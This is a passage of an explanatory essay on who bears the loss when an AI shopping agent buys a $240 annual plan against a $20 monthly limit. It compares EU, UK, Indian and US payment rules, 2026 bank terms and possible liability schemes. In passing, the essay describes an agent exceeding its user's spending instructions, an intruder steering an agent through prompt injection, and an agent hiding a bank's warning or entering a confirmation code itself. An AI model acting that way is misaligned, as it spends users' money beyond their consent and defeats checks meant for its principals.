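Card networks have their own dispute procedures, known as chargebacks, in which the user's bank reclaims the money from the seller's bank. Chargebacks can cover fraud, misdescribed purchases and charges that continue after a cancellation, on both debit and credit cards. They depend on contracts between companies, so a network can change what they cover.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

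The European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires strong customer authentication for many online payments. The customer must prove their identity with two different kinds of evidence, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint. For an online purchase, the proof must be linked to the exact amount and the seller. The United Kingdom kept similar rules after leaving the EU.

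Customers must normally authenticate themselves when they set up a recurring payment online, but not for later charges that the seller initiates. If the user approved $240 with a fingerprint, the bank has good evidence of authorization, even if the agent's summary mentioned only $20 a month. If an exemption applied and the bank did not ask for strong authentication, the user bears no loss from an unauthorized payment unless they acted fraudulently.

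Under PSD2, a bank must generally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day after it learns of it. The customer has up to 13 months to report the payment. A record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorized the payment. Customers can withdraw consent to a series of payments, after which any further charge in the series is unauthorized.

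European customers can sometimes recover payments they did authorize. They have eight weeks to reclaim a charge started by the seller if the authorization did not state the exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably expect. Someone who expected $20 has a good argument against a charge of $240. But if the agent accepted an order that stated $240, the user must first show that the agent's acceptance should not count as their own.

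Customers who pay by direct debit in euros can avoid that argument, because they can reclaim payments within eight weeks without giving a reason. In the UK, customers are entitled to an immediate refund under the Direct Debit Guarantee if the seller or the bank makes an error, but this might not cover an error by the customer's own agent. If a seller misled a British credit card user, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes the card company jointly liable for the misrepresentation, provided the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. A $240 annual plan would qualify, but a single month at $20 would fall below the minimum.

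| What went wrong | US debit card | US credit card | EU or UK card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misread the instruction | User probably pays | User probably pays | User probably pays if they authenticated the $240; otherwise unclear |
| Seller hid the annual billing | User must pursue the seller or seek a chargeback | User may withhold payment and dispute the charge | User may challenge the contract; UK credit card users can also claim from the card company |
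| Intruder steered the agent | Untested, but the user has a good case for a refund | Untested; at most $50 if the use was unauthorized | Refund if unauthorized, but harder to get if the user approved the payment |

The EU plans to replace much of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation. In 2023, the European Commission proposed extending the right to a refund without giving a reason from direct debits to card payments started by sellers. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in November 2025. The regulation's main duties will apply only after a long transition, so banks still follow PSD2 as of December 2026.

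Under the Commission's version, a user could get back a renewal payment scheduled by the seller without proving what the agent understood. Sellers have reason to object, since a subscriber could watch eight weeks of films and then ask for the money back. The refund would not cancel a valid contract, so the seller could still sue for the money, but few would go to court over $20.

### India's recurring payment rules

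India has gone further than either the United States or Europe in regulating each recurring charge. Under the Reserve Bank of India's e-mandate rules, which banks had to follow from October 2021, a customer registers each recurring payment with their bank or card issuer and confirms it with an additional security check. The amount can be fixed, or it can vary up to a maximum the customer sets for each charge.

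The card issuer must notify the customer at least 24 hours before each ordinary charge, giving the seller's name, the amount and the date. The customer can then refuse that one payment or end the mandate. The customer gets another message after the charge. The issuer must also let customers withdraw a mandate online at any time.

In 2022 the Reserve Bank of India raised the limit for recurring charges without a new security check to ₹15,000. It later set a higher limit of ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual fund investments and credit card bills. Customers must confirm again for any payment above these limits.

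An Indian user who had set a maximum of ₹2,000 would be well protected from the annual plan. At recent exchange rates, the $240 charge is more than ₹20,000, which exceeds both the user's maximum and the general limit. Even an annual renewal under an older, looser mandate would require a new confirmation.

The rules show that a bank can enforce limits on recurring payments without understanding the conversation between a customer and an agent. The customer gives the bank a maximum amount, and the bank compares each charge with it. The warning also comes from the bank, so it does not depend on the seller or the agent provider.

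However, the general limit applies to each charge, so a plan at ₹1,800 a month never reaches it, although it costs ₹21,600 a year. An agent that handles the user's messages could also file away the warning or enter the confirmation code itself. Many legitimate recurring payments by other customers also failed when the rules took effect because banks and sellers had not adapted their systems.

### What banks, card networks and providers say in 2026

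In the autumn of 2026, American banks shifted the risk of loss to their customers. On 24 November, Wells Fargo introduced terms for outside AI agents, under which any transaction an agent submits counts as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification" (quoted in Faisal, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, 2026). The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that this applies even if the agent misinterprets the customer or exceeds its limits, unless a consumer protection law provides otherwise.

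The May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for everything their human delegates did, including transactions the customers "did not want or intend". But the bank offers tools that limit what a delegate can do, and a delegate's authority ends once the bank has had a reasonable chance to act on the customer's notice. With an outside agent, customers must revoke access themselves, keep proof and show it to the bank on request. A Wells Fargo spokesperson explained that customers can revoke access outside the bank's systems, so the bank cannot always see that they have done so.

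That explanation is reasonable, but the demand for proof may go too far. Under Regulation E, a customer can end another person's authority by telling the bank, and the bank must prove that a disputed transfer was authorized. A bank cannot use its contract to remove those rights. Colliander also reports a harder question from Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, about what happens if the customer can prove they told the agent to stop and it carried on anyway.

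JPMorgan Chase changed its terms on 27 October to forbid third parties from logging in with customers' credentials. Customers who still give an outside AI access accept all the losses. Citi's customers are responsible even if an AI tool leaks their login details or is hacked, and this rule is the most likely to matter when an intruder causes the loss. Citi's terms do not apply to the bank's own agents.

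Banks have genuine security concerns. In October, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* described customers giving passwords to agents that their banks had not vetted. But banks also have a commercial interest in keeping outside agents away. Colliander points out that an agent could make banks' cheap deposits more expensive by moving savings to the account with the best interest rate.

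PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* reported on 7 December 2026 that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies on agents are unfair. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that finance lawyers expect litigation. Courts may still take years to settle who bears the loss, partly because customers often agree to private arbitration. Wells Fargo's May agreement requires arbitration for most disputes and rules out class actions. An arbitrator's decision on one $240 charge would not bind a court in the next case.

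Card networks have been more cautious about assigning blame. In *Inside agentic commerce*, Mastercard executives Reiskind, McWaters and Vale (2026) imagine an agent that is told to buy blue pants and orders underwear, which is what "pants" means in Britain. They ask whether the retailer, the agent's developer or the user should pay, but leave the question open. American Express has taken on some of the risk itself. Its Agent Purchase Protection extends the company's safeguards to purchases that AI agents make, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*.

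Agent providers' terms tend to favour the provider, as Link's do by making users responsible for what their agents buy. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 limit the company's total liability to $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Someone with a free account could therefore recover at most $100 of the $240, and someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover all of it, but both would have to prove that OpenAI was at fault. Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, proposes that AI financial products should not impose mandatory arbitration or let the company change the contract unilaterally.

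In November 2026, lawyers and payment specialists discussed these conflicts at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) explains that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. An enforcement attorney from New York said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

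### Should the user pay?

Banks' new terms put the loss on the user, who chose the agent and gave it access. This rule encourages people to choose a careful provider, set narrow limits and revoke access they no longer need. It is also easy to administer, since nobody has to investigate what the user told the agent to do. Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at Forrester, considers it reasonable for banks to act now, while few people use agents.

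A user can do little to stop an agent from misreading a clear instruction, because they cannot inspect the model or test it on a thousand subscription pages. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, says in Colliander's article that consumers approve goals rather than every click. Making users pay for every mistake would push careful people back to approving every purchase and leave the company that could fix the software with little reason to do so.

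### Should the agent provider pay?

The New York attorney's proposal would give providers that reason. Suppose an agent wrongly accepts an annual plan once in every 500 subscriptions, and each mistake costs the user $200. The average loss is 40 cents per subscription. An extra check that costs 10 cents per subscription and catches half the mistakes prevents 20 cents of that loss. A provider that bears the losses will run the check, but one that does not can save 10 cents by skipping it.

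Bill Demchak, the chief executive of PNC, a large American bank, also wants AI developers to bear responsibility. He has an obvious interest, since banks would otherwise face many of the claims. He may still be right about misread instructions, because only the provider has a record of both what the user said and what the agent did.

Holding providers liable is difficult because users do not always give clear instructions or make honest claims. Someone who likes annual discounts could mean "up to $20 a month" as an average that allows an annual plan, but a user who regrets buying one could blame the agent. Providers might respond by asking for approval constantly, charging more or refusing to handle subscriptions. A small developer that gives its agent away may have no money to pay claims, so providers would need insurance or a shared compensation fund.

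Provider liability works best when the instruction sets a limit that software can check. If the user said "no annual plans" and the agent bought one, the provider should pay. If the instruction was ambiguous and the agent clearly reported the annual billing before the charge, the user should bear more of the risk.

### Should the seller pay?

A seller that hides annual billing should refund the customer, whether a person or an agent read the page. The seller made the misleading page and can correct it more easily than anyone else. Chargebacks help enforce this rule by taking the money back from the seller without a lawsuit.

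Making sellers pay for every unwanted purchase would be harder to justify. It would encourage them to offer monthly plans and easy refunds, which would help users. But an honest seller that displayed "$240 a year" cannot know that the agent had a monthly limit. If sellers had to refund every purchase an agent made by misunderstanding its instructions, they might block all agents, including those that cancel subscriptions.

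As a modest compromise, a seller could refund an annual plan in full if the user reports the mistake within a few days and has hardly used the service. This costs sellers of software or films little, and it would resolve many disputes without anyone having to decide who was at fault.

### Should the bank pay?

Banks already refund most unauthorized payments, which gives them a reason to invest in detecting fraud. If they also had to refund agents' mistakes, they might warn customers about new recurring charges or refuse payments above a limit, as Indian banks must. Users would get their money back from a company they already know how to contact. Banks can also spread losses across millions of customers.

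However, a bank cannot prevent a mistake it cannot detect. "There's nothing in the payment stack today that thinks about intent," Jill Willard of the payments company Ixopay says in PYMNTS's *Smarter Tokens Could Make AI Purchases Auditable* (2026). The fees are also small. Under the cap the Federal Reserve set in 2011, a large bank would earn about 33 cents on a $240 debit card payment, so one refund would use up the fees from more than 700 payments. A bank that had to pay these refunds would probably stop serving agents it did not control.

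### Refund first, settle later

When a charge clearly exceeds the user's recorded limits, a bank or wallet could refund it before the companies settle who is liable, then recover the money from whoever caused the loss. The seller would pay if it had hidden the annual billing, and the agent provider would if the agent had misread the instruction.

In the intruder case, the provider should usually pay as well, because it decides how much power the agent has, even though it cannot rule out prompt injection. But if the bank or wallet company had a signed mandate with a $20 limit and still allowed the $240 payment, it should bear the loss instead.

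This arrangement depends on evidence. Since a signed mandate may contain the agent's own mistakes, the provider should also keep the user's original instruction. If the provider cannot produce it, the user's account should normally prevail, because otherwise a provider could improve its chances in a dispute by keeping poor records. Sharing these records would expose private information, but a bank needs only the words that set the limits and the agent's report of the deal.

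Some users would falsely claim that an agent exceeded its instructions, as some file false chargebacks today. A reporting deadline and a check for continued use of the service would discourage many of them. For example, someone who kept using a photo editor every day would have trouble arguing that they never wanted the annual plan.
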